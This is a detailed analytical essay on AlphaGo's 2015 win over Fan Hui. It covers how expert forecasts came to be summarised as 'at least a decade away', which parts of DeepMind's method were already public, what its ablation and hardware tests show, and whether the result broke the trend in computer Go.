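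Forecasts of ten years also turn up suspiciously often. Hsu gave that figure in 2007. A Go forum user gave it when Zen reached 5 dan on KGS, in a discussion titled *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that seems to date from 2011 or 2012. Coulom gave it in 2014, and Manning's Go players still had ten years left in 2015. These were different people, but if they had all been following the programs' progress closely, the later forecasts should have been shorter than the earlier ones. "Ten years" may often have meant little more than "not soon, but in my lifetime". In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon also predicted that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

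### Which professional, and which win

The size of the error in Coulom's forecast depends on whether it was about beating any professional or the best one. Levinovitz had just watched programs play a 9-dan professional when he asked Coulom about winning "without a handicap", so he most likely meant players of that class. If Coulom expected such a win in 2024, he should have expected a program to beat Fan somewhat earlier.

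The seven steps from Fan's rank, 2-dan professional, to 9-dan are worth about two stones. At Bostrom's rate of one stone a year, a program that could beat a leading 9-dan in 2024 would have been able to beat Fan in about 2022. AlphaGo beat him in October 2015, about six years before Coulom would have expected it on this reading. By this rough estimate, the usual figure of ten years is too large for the event DeepMind announced.

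DeepMind was not always careful to distinguish the two events. Hassabis did so in his blog post, but Silver and colleagues ended their paper by saying that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players", although the only professional it had faced in a formal match was a 2-dan.

### How "at least a decade away" became the standard figure

Silver and colleagues end the abstract of their Nature paper by calling the defeat of a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", without saying who had thought so. They repeat the claim in nearly the same words in the body of the paper, where they cite an article by Schaeffer from 2000, one by Martin Müller from 2002 and Levinovitz's article in Wired.

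The first two forecasts were far too old to show what experts believed in 2015, since both appeared before Monte Carlo tree search, when the best programs were still weak amateurs. Schaeffer's article in AI Magazine, published between those two dates, gives an idea of what experts expected at the time. Schaeffer predicted "many decades", much longer than the forecast in Nature, and cited Müller in support. Someone who said in 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away would have been right, because AlphaGo came 13 years later.

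The claim about recent opinion therefore depends on the Wired article, where Coulom was the only living Go programmer to give a dated forecast. His "maybe ten years" from March 2014 meant 2024, about eight and a half years after AlphaGo played Fan. To get "at least a decade" from this, a reader has to drop the "maybe", restart the count in 2015 and rely on Levinovitz's own comment that ten years might be too optimistic. The reader also has to apply a forecast that was probably about leading professionals to a win over a 2-dan professional.

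Newspapers and websites then made the claim broader. On 28 January, Conn's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, reported that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade. Conn described the event as a win over "some of the best Go players in the world", which AlphaGo had not yet achieved. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher and co-founder of the institute, told her that many experts had not expected AI to "crack Go" in the next decade. Three days later, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) reposted part of an article that attributed the same view to "researchers". It also used the verb "crack", which could refer either to the win AlphaGo had achieved or to a win over the best players.

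Within four days, one programmer's qualified guess was being repeated as the opinion of a whole profession. The claim could still be true, since Bostrom had independently estimated about a decade, Levy had estimated twice that, and Diamond and Manning remembered expecting something similar. But the references in Nature support only the much weaker claim that a leading Go programmer had guessed ten years and others had thought it might take longer.

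### Brundage's objection

More generally, Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, and he described claims that victory had been far off as "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Readers would think either that the consensus was a decade or that the experts had been right, depending on whether they had heard only from Coulom or only from Bowling. Brundage added that he and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic.

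Brundage also argued that experts' surprise should not carry much weight. Earlier research on forecasting had found that explicit models usually do better than intuition, and quantitative forecasts of technology generally do better than qualitative ones. Yamashita, who extended a trend, had come closer than Coulom, who gave a gut feeling. Brundage doubted that any such calculation in the years before the match would have given a date ten or more years away. He allowed that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but thought forecasters should have expected some jump once a company put far more people, data and hardware into the problem.

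The criticism of the evidence is sound, but Brundage's own evidence has the same weakness, because he also chose his examples. He reported Bowling's forecast and Champandard's recollection only after the result was known, and a general agreement that Google could speed up progress is not a forecast of when it would. Brundage named only one trend calculation, Yamashita's, and acknowledged that an updated version would have given a later date. Bostrom also started from a trend but forecast a decade, which counts against the idea that anyone who used a trend would have got close.

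Brundage also conceded that the result had surprised well-informed people, including AI experts, and that Coulom was "hardly ignorant" of the subject. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn that people in her field had thought such a program would come one day but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Rossi did not work on Go programs, so her surprise is evidence about opinion in AI generally. Fotland, who did work on them, was just as surprised.

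Without a poll, the ten named forecasts cannot show whether most researchers would have said five years, ten or thirty, because journalists and authors did not choose them at random. The forecasts that can be dated ranged widely, from Yamashita's four years to Schaeffer's many decades, with well-qualified people at both ends.

### The survey that came too late

Katja Grace and four colleagues systematically surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey came too late to record earlier opinions. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when they sent out their questions, so there was no point in asking when a program would beat a top player.

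The survey asked instead about a harder feat: when would a program beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played? According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played around a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life, so the new program would have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games. A researcher could expect this to take many years and still have correctly predicted AlphaGo's victory, so the answers are not evidence that researchers had expected to wait another decade for that victory.

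## Which parts of AlphaGo's method were already public, and what its tests show

A few months after the announcement, Yuandong Tian, who built Facebook's Go program, analyzed AlphaGo's components in *A simple analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016). The paper lists a policy network that proposes moves, a much faster and cruder method of choosing moves in simulated games, a value network that estimates who is winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search that combines them. The methods for building the policy network and attaching it to a search were public by the end of 2014. DeepMind first described the value network, and the self-play training that made it possible, in the Nature paper.

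### The policy network

A policy network gives each point on the board a probability that a strong player would move there. The Go networks of 2014 and 2015 were convolutional, a type that had recently done very well at recognising images. The program describes a position as a stack of 19-by-19 grids, each recording one fact about every point, such as whether it holds a black stone. The network's first layer slides small squares of weights, called filters, over these grids. Each filter produces a new grid with high numbers wherever the pattern it detects occurs. The next layer does the same with the new grids, so later layers can respond to patterns that cover more of the board. The last layer produces one number per point, and the program converts these into probabilities that add up to 1.

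Training uses positions from human games. If p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, and a human played a there, each weight σ changes in proportion to

∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

which makes the human's move slightly more probable next time. After millions of such changes, the researchers test the network on games outside the training set and count how often its most probable move is the one the player chose.

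Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network of this kind at the University of Edinburgh. They used two collections of about 16.5 million positions each, one from professional games and one from games between strong players on KGS. The network predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the moves on KGS. The best earlier results they knew of were 36.9% and 40.9%. Training took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once.

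Clark and Storkey improved their network by forcing it to give mirror-image answers to mirror-image positions, which cut the number of separate weights to about an eighth. They also withheld the previous moves, because a network that had them might learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the position. The network then played whole games without search, choosing the move it rated most probable. It beat GNU Go, an older program without Monte Carlo search, in 85 to 91% of games and Fuego in 12 to 14%. They estimated its rank at 4 or 5 kyu.

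Their "most obvious next step" was to put such a network into a full Go program with Monte Carlo tree search, which they thought could surpass the existing programs. They also suggested reinforcement learning. Other Go programmers were discussing the paper within days. Álvaro Begué wrote in a forum thread named after the paper that most of them were excited about it and that several had been considering similar ideas.

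DeepMind's own paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), came out the same month. It was written by Maddison, Huang and two colleagues, all of whom also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. They trained a 12-layer network on positions from 160,000 KGS games, and it predicted 55.2% of the moves. Huang, a 6 dan according to the paper, predicted about 52% on a sample of the same positions. The player's rank was part of the network's input, so the researchers could set it to predict 9-dan moves even though most of the games came from weaker players. Set to 9 dan, it won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent, compared with 49% when set to 1 dan.

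Larger networks played much better. A small three-layer network won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, and the 12-layer one won 97.2%. The 12-layer network also won 11% of its games against Pachi, a free Monte Carlo program that simulated 100,000 games per move. Maddison and colleagues noted that the network still underfitted its data, which means a larger one would probably do better.

They had also combined their network with a search program, as Clark and Storkey were recommending. The network was much slower than the search. It needed 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, while the search simulated about 47,000 games per second. Their program therefore kept searching while it waited for the network's probabilities, and used them when they arrived. With 100,000 simulated games per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games. But they reported no games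 between it and Crazy Stone, Zen or Pachi, so readers could not tell how strong it was.

Facebook's work became public on 19 November 2015, eight days after Nature received DeepMind's manuscript. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a network to predict the next three moves instead of one. It played well after about two weeks of training on four GPUs. Its accuracy of about 57% was only about two percentage points higher than DeepMind's, yet the best version won 73.7% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move. The two groups used different versions of Pachi, but that can hardly explain the gap in win rates. Tian and Zhu also found that networks with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in strength.

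With a modest tree search, Facebook's program beat Pachi in 95.5% of games, though Pachi was running only 10,000 simulations per move. Facebook's bots on KGS, which played without search, were at 1 to 2 dan, and its researchers described them as "still way behind" Zen and Crazy Stone at 6 dan. Coulom sent the paper's abstract to other Go programmers in *Facebook Go AI*, a message to their mailing list. On 25 November, in *Go at Facebook*, Kierulf (2015) asked whether Facebook and Google would "have a chance against the top programs". AlphaGo had beaten Fan seven weeks earlier, but Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, knew nothing about Google's work beyond Hassabis's hint.

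AlphaGo's policy network closely resembled the one from December 2014. It had 13 layers and was trained on the same amount of data, 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. Silver and colleagues give its accuracy as 57.0% and compare this with 44.4% for other research groups. The comparison was fair when they submitted the paper, but it leaves out DeepMind's own earlier result of 55.2%. The network that played Fan scored 55.4%, while the 57.0% came from a larger network that averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

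DeepMind had a good reason to use the smaller, less accurate network. The larger network beat it in 69% of games without search, but won only 5% inside AlphaGo's search. The larger network took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

The match network predicted moves hardly better than its predecessor, but it was a much stronger player. Without search, it won 55% of its games against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move, while the 2014 network had won 11% against Pachi running 100,000. The training games may explain some of this difference. Silver and colleagues write that the match network's games came from players of 6 to 9 dan, whereas Maddison and colleagues describe the players in the 2014 network's games as "of varying rank".

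### Training by self-play

The next stage of training was not public. DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and had it play complete games against earlier versions of itself. Each game ended with a result z, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The weights ρ then changed in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for every move in the game. This is the formula for learning from human moves with z added. The winner's moves become more probable and the loser's less so.

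The rule also rewards bad moves that happen to occur in a won game. Over many games, though, bad moves occur more often in losses than in wins, so the errors mostly cancel out. DeepMind picked each opponent at random from a pool of earlier versions of the network, adding the current version every 500 rounds. Without this variety, the network might have learned only how to beat its latest version. This stage ran for one day on 50 GPUs and covered 10,000 rounds of 128 games each, or 1.28 million games.

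The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Again playing without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% that the earlier DeepMind network had achieved, which made self-play look like an enormous advance. But by the time the paper appeared, Facebook had published a figure of 73.7% for a network trained only on human games. Given the improved network's record against the original, self-play still seems to have helped a good deal, but much less than a rise from 11% to 85% suggests.

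The learning rule dates from 1992, and Clark and Storkey had suggested something similar. But outsiders lacked evidence that it worked on a large Go network.

To propose moves during a game, AlphaGo used the original network, trained on human moves, which gave better results in this role than the network improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network was useful mainly for producing training games for the value network.

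### The value network

A value network takes a position and returns a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Programmers had tried something similar before. Maddison and colleagues mention small networks from 1994 and 1996 that learned from self-play to predict which territory each side would end up with. One of them, NeuroGo, reached about 13 kyu on the full board. The idea was already public, but the published results gave little reason to pursue it.

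DeepMind first tried the obvious method, training the network on all the positions from the KGS games to predict who won. The network overfitted, meaning that it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between its estimate and the actual result) was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on positions from new games.

The cause is that the 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, an average of about 184 positions per game. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone, and they all share the same result. A network can therefore score well by memorising the games and their winners.

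DeepMind solved this problem by taking just one position from each game. The human games would have provided only 160,000 examples, which was far too few, so DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games.

1. The program picked a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. The network trained on human moves played both sides for the first U − 1 moves.
3. The program made one completely random legal move.
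4. The self-play network finished the game for both sides.
5. The program stored the position after the random move, together with the final result, and discarded the rest.

The random move and the varying starting point made the positions more diverse. After a week of training on them with 50 GPUs, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between these errors had almost disappeared, which is the important change. The fall from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the 0.37 comes from human games and the 0.234 from self-play games.

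A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation. This gave Go programmers a usable way to score a position without playing it out, which they had lacked for decades.

Rival programmers saw at once that the value network was the new part. On the day of the announcement, Coulom (2016), in *Game Over*, told the mailing list that learning such a network was the paper's "most original idea" and seemed "extremely efficient". Hideki Kato replied that he had once imagined one but "didn't think such value networks can be trained in practice", and he credited the computing power of the cloud. Brian Sheppard, who wrote the Scrabble program Maven, was "blown away", and said he had never seen anything to make him confident that whole-board evaluation could work inside a Monte Carlo search. These comments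 are good evidence of what specialists had thought, because they concern one technical idea that the programmers admitted they had dismissed.

Kato's remark about computing power was apt. If a game lasts 200 moves and the network needs 4.8 milliseconds for each, thirty million games would take one GPU about 333 days, though processing many positions at once would shorten this. Silver and colleagues do not say what hardware they used for these games. The three training stages they do describe would take a single GPU about 207 weeks, including 150 weeks to train the policy network on human games. Part of this scale was already public, because in 2014 Maddison and colleagues had mentioned training on 50 GPUs.

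### How the search uses the networks

AlphaGo's search follows the same cycle as other Monte Carlo programs, but the networks decide where it goes and how it scores what it finds. For every move the program keeps three numbers. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Q is the average score of those tries. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest

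Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

The bonus u is large for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the search tries them. The formula is u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), and DeepMind set c to 5. The rule is a variant of one published in 2011.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits in a position where only three moves matter. The square root of 100 is 10, so u = 50P/(1 + N).

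| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | −0.10 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The program follows B. The policy network prefers A, but B has produced better results so far. When the search reaches a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf, it scores it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a quick simulated game to the end gives a result z. The score of the leaf is

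V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ set to 0.5, so the two count equally. If the value network gives −0.2 and the simulated game ends in a loss, V = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. The average for B drops from 0.20 to (34 × 0.20 − 0.6)/35, or about 0.18. After the update B scores 0.596 and A scores 0.602, so the next visit goes to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

An ordinary Monte Carlo program gives a large bonus to any move it has hardly tried. If AlphaGo's policy network gave a fourth move a probability of 0.1%, that move's bonus before its first visit would be only 0.05, and AlphaGo would ignore it in this example. Ignoring such moves saves a lot of computation, but AlphaGo can then overlook a good move that strong human players would almost never choose.

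The moves in the simulated games come from a simple pattern-matching formula, also trained on human games. It predicts only 24.2% of human moves but takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network. Crazy Stone had used a fast learned policy like this for years.

| Part of AlphaGo | Public before 27 January 2016? |
|---|---|
| Policy network trained on human games | Yes, from Clark and Storkey, Maddison and colleagues, and Tian and Zhu |
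| Joining a policy network to tree search | Yes, in early versions from DeepMind and Facebook |
| Fast move choice in simulated games | Yes, in earlier Go programs |
| Improving a large policy network by self-play | Suggested, but no results for Go |
| Value network trained on one position per game | No |
| Mixing the value network with simulated games | No |
| Hardware | Training on 50 GPUs, yes; the match machines, no |

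### Games against other programs

DeepMind tested AlphaGo in a private tournament against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, with five seconds per move. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games, losing one to Zen. The version that played Fan ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won every game against the other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

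AlphaGo's 494 wins in 495 games prove that it was much stronger than the other programs, but they are a poor measure of the gap, because a program twice as far ahead would have won about as many. The handicap games are more informative. When it gave its opponents four stones, the single-machine AlphaGo beat Crazy Stone in 77% of games (95% confidence interval 69 to 84%), Zen in 86% and Pachi in 99%. In March 2014 Crazy Stone had needed four stones to win a game against a leading professional, but with the same handicap it lost most of its games to AlphaGo.

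However, the two handicaps were not quite equal. DeepMind let AlphaGo keep White's compensation points because it had trained the value network with compensation fixed at 7.5 points. By DeepMind's reckoning, this made four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half. At 13 points per move, that gave Crazy Stone a lead of about 39 points at the start instead of 45.

### Removing one part at a time

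DeepMind also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts missing, and these tests give the best evidence of how much each part mattered. When the policy network was missing, a simpler pattern-based formula supplied the move probabilities. All versions ran on a single machine with five seconds per move.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Simulated games | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
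| No value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| No simulated games | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Value network alone | No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, without search | Yes | No | No | 1,517 |
| Simulated games alone | No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 on the same scale and Zen 1,888. Without its two networks, AlphaGo was a fairly ordinary Monte Carlo program, more than 400 points weaker than either rival, so its strength did not come from an improved version of the older search method.

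Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The policy network, whose design had been public for a year, thus made more difference than the value network, which DeepMind had kept secret. The version without a value network used essentially the published method, a good policy network inside a tree search. It beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games, and in about half when Crazy Stone had four extra stones. In the forum thread *Paper discussion*, Petr Baudiš, one of the developers of Pachi, pointed out that anyone who built this version would be reproducing Facebook's paper.

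Facebook's program was far below that level in November 2015, so the method was not enough by itself. DeepMind had also put in a lot of engineering work and hardware. But the result suggests that ideas already in print could produce a big improvement over Crazy Stone.

Judging by DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo probably needed its value network, the secret part of the method, to beat a professional like Fan. DeepMind fixed its scale by giving Fan his published rating of 2,908. The version without a value network was rated 2,416, so by the Elo formula it would have won about 6% of its games against him. The match hardware added 250 points to the complete program. If it had added as much to the version without a value network, that figure would have risen to about 20%. The complete match version was rated 3,140, for which the formula gives 79%.

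The ratings are not precise enough to rely on heavily. The version without a value network was rated 239 points above the one without simulated games, so it should have won about 80% of their games, but it won 61%. When AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, the ratings implied it should win about 89% of games, but it won 77%. A single rating per program cannot reflect that some programs do better against particular opponents.

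The comparison may also understate the strength of the incomplete versions. DeepMind reassigned the GPUs when it removed a network, but Silver and colleagues do not mention adjusting other settings, such as c, to suit what remained. A carefully tuned program without a value network might have rated somewhat higher than 2,416, so the ranking of the parts is more reliable than the exact differences in rating.

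### Adding more processors

In another set of games, with two seconds per move, DeepMind varied the hardware. A search thread is one of several searches running in parallel in the same tree.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
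| 40 (the match version) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

More hardware helped, but with diminishing returns. The match version had about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine, and it gained 250 points, or roughly 55 for each doubling of hardware. The largest version had 60% more of both than the match version and gained another 28 points. It won 53% of its games against the match version, with a confidence interval from 39 to 67%, so it may not have been stronger.

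The 557-point gain from using two GPUs instead of one looks more like the result of a bottleneck than a general effect of adding GPUs. Baudiš suspected that 40 search threads had been waiting for a single GPU. He guessed that a one-GPU version with eight threads would reach about 2,500, still far above Crazy Stone.

AlphaGo therefore had most of its lead over other programs when running on one machine, without the 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs of the distributed version. The extra hardware mattered more against Fan, because the single-machine version was rated 18 points below him and the formula predicts that it would win 47% of their games. The test covers only the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, and DeepMind did not report how less training affected its strength.

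These gains also come from games between closely related programs. A version that searches a little deeper than an otherwise identical one can beat it regularly by catching the same mistakes one move earlier, but this may not help as much against a person who makes different mistakes.

### What outsiders could check

Silver and colleagues described their method in unusual detail, listing the networks' inputs and layers, the search settings, and the winning rates between almost every pair of programs, with confidence intervals. A well-equipped team could have tried to rebuild AlphaGo from the paper. When Huang told other Go programmers about the match, he directed them to the paper and the games. But DeepMind did not release the code, so nobody outside the company could run AlphaGo and repeat the tests.

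Baudiš calculated that anyone rebuilding AlphaGo would need 150 GPU-weeks to train the policy network alone, which is almost three years for a hobbyist with one GPU. He also said the best open-source network predicted only about 50% of moves.

DeepMind chose the tournament's opponents, time limit and machines. It said it had used the latest available version of each program and the best hardware that program supported. Other people could buy Crazy Stone and Zen and test them under the same conditions, but they could not check AlphaGo's performance. A mistake in setting up a rival program could have made that program lose some games, but it could hardly explain AlphaGo's 494 wins out of 495, or its winning record while giving four stones to three different programs.

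The component tests are more open to doubt. They compare versions of AlphaGo that existed only inside DeepMind, and the differences are small enough that a poorly chosen setting could affect the result. Facebook's results give some independent support to the claim that a policy network greatly strengthens a tree search. In January 2016 there was no such support for the value network. Coulom and the others praised it after reading the paper, without having tried it.

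Fan's games are a different kind of evidence, since they had an outside referee and anyone could replay the five formal ones. They are also the only link between DeepMind's ratings for programs and the ratings of human players, so every program's place on the human scale depends on ten games against one professional. DeepMind added all ten to the tournament results without adjusting for the much longer time Fan and AlphaGo had to play.

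## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go

AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier Go programs, but those programs had been improving for years, and at that rate a stronger one would have appeared by October 2015 even without AlphaGo. Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends on how much stronger it was than that program would have been.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects cases in which a technology advanced much further in one step than its earlier trend would have led people to expect. It calls such a step a discontinuity and measures it in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so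 the advance came 95 years early. As a formula:

years ahead = (new level − last level) / earlier gain per year − years since the last level

The earlier gain is the average gain between the first and last points of the trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier points followed a clear enough line for the new one to be a real departure. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has no discontinuity.

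AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, such as bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, yet 18 of them, including chess, had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, also by AI Impacts, finds only a four-year jump, in 2008, in an otherwise very regular record from 1984 to 2018, and attributes part of it to new hardware. AI Impacts did not complete a study of Go, but its formula for measuring jumps works for any game in which programs have comparable ratings.

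### The best programs before AlphaGo

Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that a version of Zen had gained close to one dan a year on KGS since 2009. Other programs' KGS ranks gave about the same rate. For the 1990s she used the Ing challenges, in which the year's best program played strong teenage trainees with a large handicap. Programs gained a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and once went three years without falling.

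Comparing ranks with results from handicap games requires a common scale. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts a 1-dan professional at 6⅓ amateur dan and a 9-dan professional at 9, with a third of a stone between professional ranks. It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½. A program that plays evenly with a 9-dan professional when given four stones is therefore at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 amateur dan. The table uses these rules for the handicap games.

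| Date | Program | Evidence | Amateur level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk | Won two of three games against 6-dan trainees at 11 stones | About 6 kyu |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Beat Catalin Taranu (5p) at 7 stones | About 1 dan |
| August 2010 | Zen | KGS rank | 3 dan |
| Mid-2011 | Zen | KGS rank | 5 dan |
| 2012 | Zen | Beat Takemiya Masaki (9p) at 5 stones, then at 4 | 5.5 dan |
| 2013 and 2014 | Crazy Stone and Zen | Won two of four games against 9-dan professionals at 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
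| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | KGS rank | 6 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Beat Cho Chikun (9p) at 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Lost to Cho Chikun at 3 stones | Probably below 6.5 dan |
| November 2015 | Zen and Crazy Stone | KGS rank | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | KGS rank, held briefly | About 7 dan |
| March 2016 | Zen | Beat Kobayashi Koichi (9p) at 3 stones | 6.5 dan |

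The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well from 2011 on, although most of the handicap entries depend on one or two games. The ranks come from different countries and servers, and the hardware varied greatly. According to computer-go.info, one event in November 2014 used dual-core laptops.

Ratings from games between programs go back to 2006, when Monte Carlo search came into use. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the top ratings on CGOS, a server where programs play one another. These ratings rose slowly until 2012, when the server shut down until 2015. In 2016 the top rating on the full board was far higher than before the shutdown, while the top rating on the 9-by-9 board had hardly changed. Neural networks arrived during the shutdown, so the graph cannot show how suddenly the full-board rating rose.

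### How far ahead AlphaGo was

The simplest calculation uses KGS ranks. Programs rose from 3 dan in August 2010 to 6 dan by March 2014, a gain of three dan in 3.6 years, or 0.84 a year. AlphaGo never had a public KGS rank, but DeepMind had tested it against Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues treat 230 Elo points as roughly one amateur dan on KGS. The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 points above Crazy Stone, or 4.2 dan, and the version that played Fan was 1,211 points above it, or 5.3 dan. Crazy Stone did slightly better in its handicap games than these ratings imply, so it is reasonable to round down to four and five dan.

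AlphaGo played Fan 1.6 years after March 2014. The match version was therefore

5 / 0.84 − 1.6 = 4.4 years ahead

and the single-machine version 3.2 years. These figures depend heavily on where the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Gain per year | Single machine | Match version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, about 6 kyu | 0.68 dan | 4.3 years ahead | 5.8 years ahead |
| August 2010, 3 dan | 0.84 dan | 3.2 years ahead | 4.4 years ahead |
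| Mid-2011, 5 dan | 0.36 dan | 9.4 years ahead | 12.2 years ahead |
| Grace's rate for Zen | 1 dan | 2.4 years ahead | 3.4 years ahead |

Measuring the trend from mid-2011 puts the match version of AlphaGo past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But that trend is based on only two points, and it starts just after Zen had risen two dan in under a year. A fast year followed by slow ones may be ordinary noise around a steadier rate, so this evidence is too weak to establish a robust discontinuity.

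The date when programs reached the last level matters just as much. Crazy Stone was at 6 dan in March 2014, but a program may have reached that level earlier, and Zen's win over Takemiya with a four-stone handicap suggests that one nearly had by 2012. If programs reached 6 dan in mid-2012, they had been gaining about 1.6 dan a year. At that rate they would have gained five more by the summer of 2015, and AlphaGo would have fit the trend.

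Games against people give a lower estimate of AlphaGo's strength. Computer-go.info's scale puts Fan, a 2-dan professional, at 6⅔ amateur dan. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against him, which corresponds to about one more dan, so its level was about 7.7, or 2.2 dan above Zen's 5.5 in 2012. Programs had gained about 0.7 dan a year by this measure from Handtalk in 1997 to Zen in 2012, so AlphaGo made three years' progress in a little over three years. If the 5.5-dan level is dated to 2014 instead, AlphaGo was not quite two years ahead of the trend.

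Crazy Stone is 979 points, or more than four amateur dan, below Fan in DeepMind's ratings, but little more than one dan below him on the handicap scale. DeepMind's ratings connect the two only through AlphaGo, so they exaggerate the distance if AlphaGo was especially good at beating other programs. The handicap scale assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level, which may make the distance too small. Crazy Stone's other games against people are consistent with a rank of 5 or 6 dan. In 2014 it lost a match without a handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, but won the first game.

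AlphaGo Fan was most likely two to five years ahead of the trend. This lead is about the size of the 2008 jump in chess and well short of ten years. The Go record is also too sparse and uneven for a jump of that size to count as robust.

### The slowdown and the gains of the last few months

Silver and colleagues' main chart compares AlphaGo with other programs at a single date, so it doesn't show how fast the others had been improving. They barely improved between 2012 and 2015. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and programs still needed four stones in March 2015. Crazy Stone tried three stones that year and resigned, according to CWI's list of the Densei-sen games. Someone who had followed Go programs only since 2012 would have seen AlphaGo as a much sharper break than it appears against a longer record.

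Brundage pointed out in March 2016 that the chart also leaves out the latest rival programs. Facebook's strongest version, darkfmcts3, had reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months before. Its developers said it would have beaten a version of Zen in a recent tournament if not for a glitch. In January, Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, was briefly ranked around 7 dan, reportedly because its programmer had added neural networks.

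Zen19X's brief 7-dan rank could have been a lucky streak, and Brundage is the only source for it. But Zen's other results also suggest that it had become stronger. According to computer-go.info, a program called Abakus won the KGS tournaments of 29 November and 6 December 2015, and Zen won the next one, on 10 January 2016. In March, Zen beat Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap, becoming the first program to do so against a 9-dan professional at the Densei-sen. If Zen19X was a 7 dan, AlphaGo Fan was about four dan ahead of its best rival on the day of the announcement, instead of five. Brundage thought the newer programs would narrow the gap slightly but not close it.

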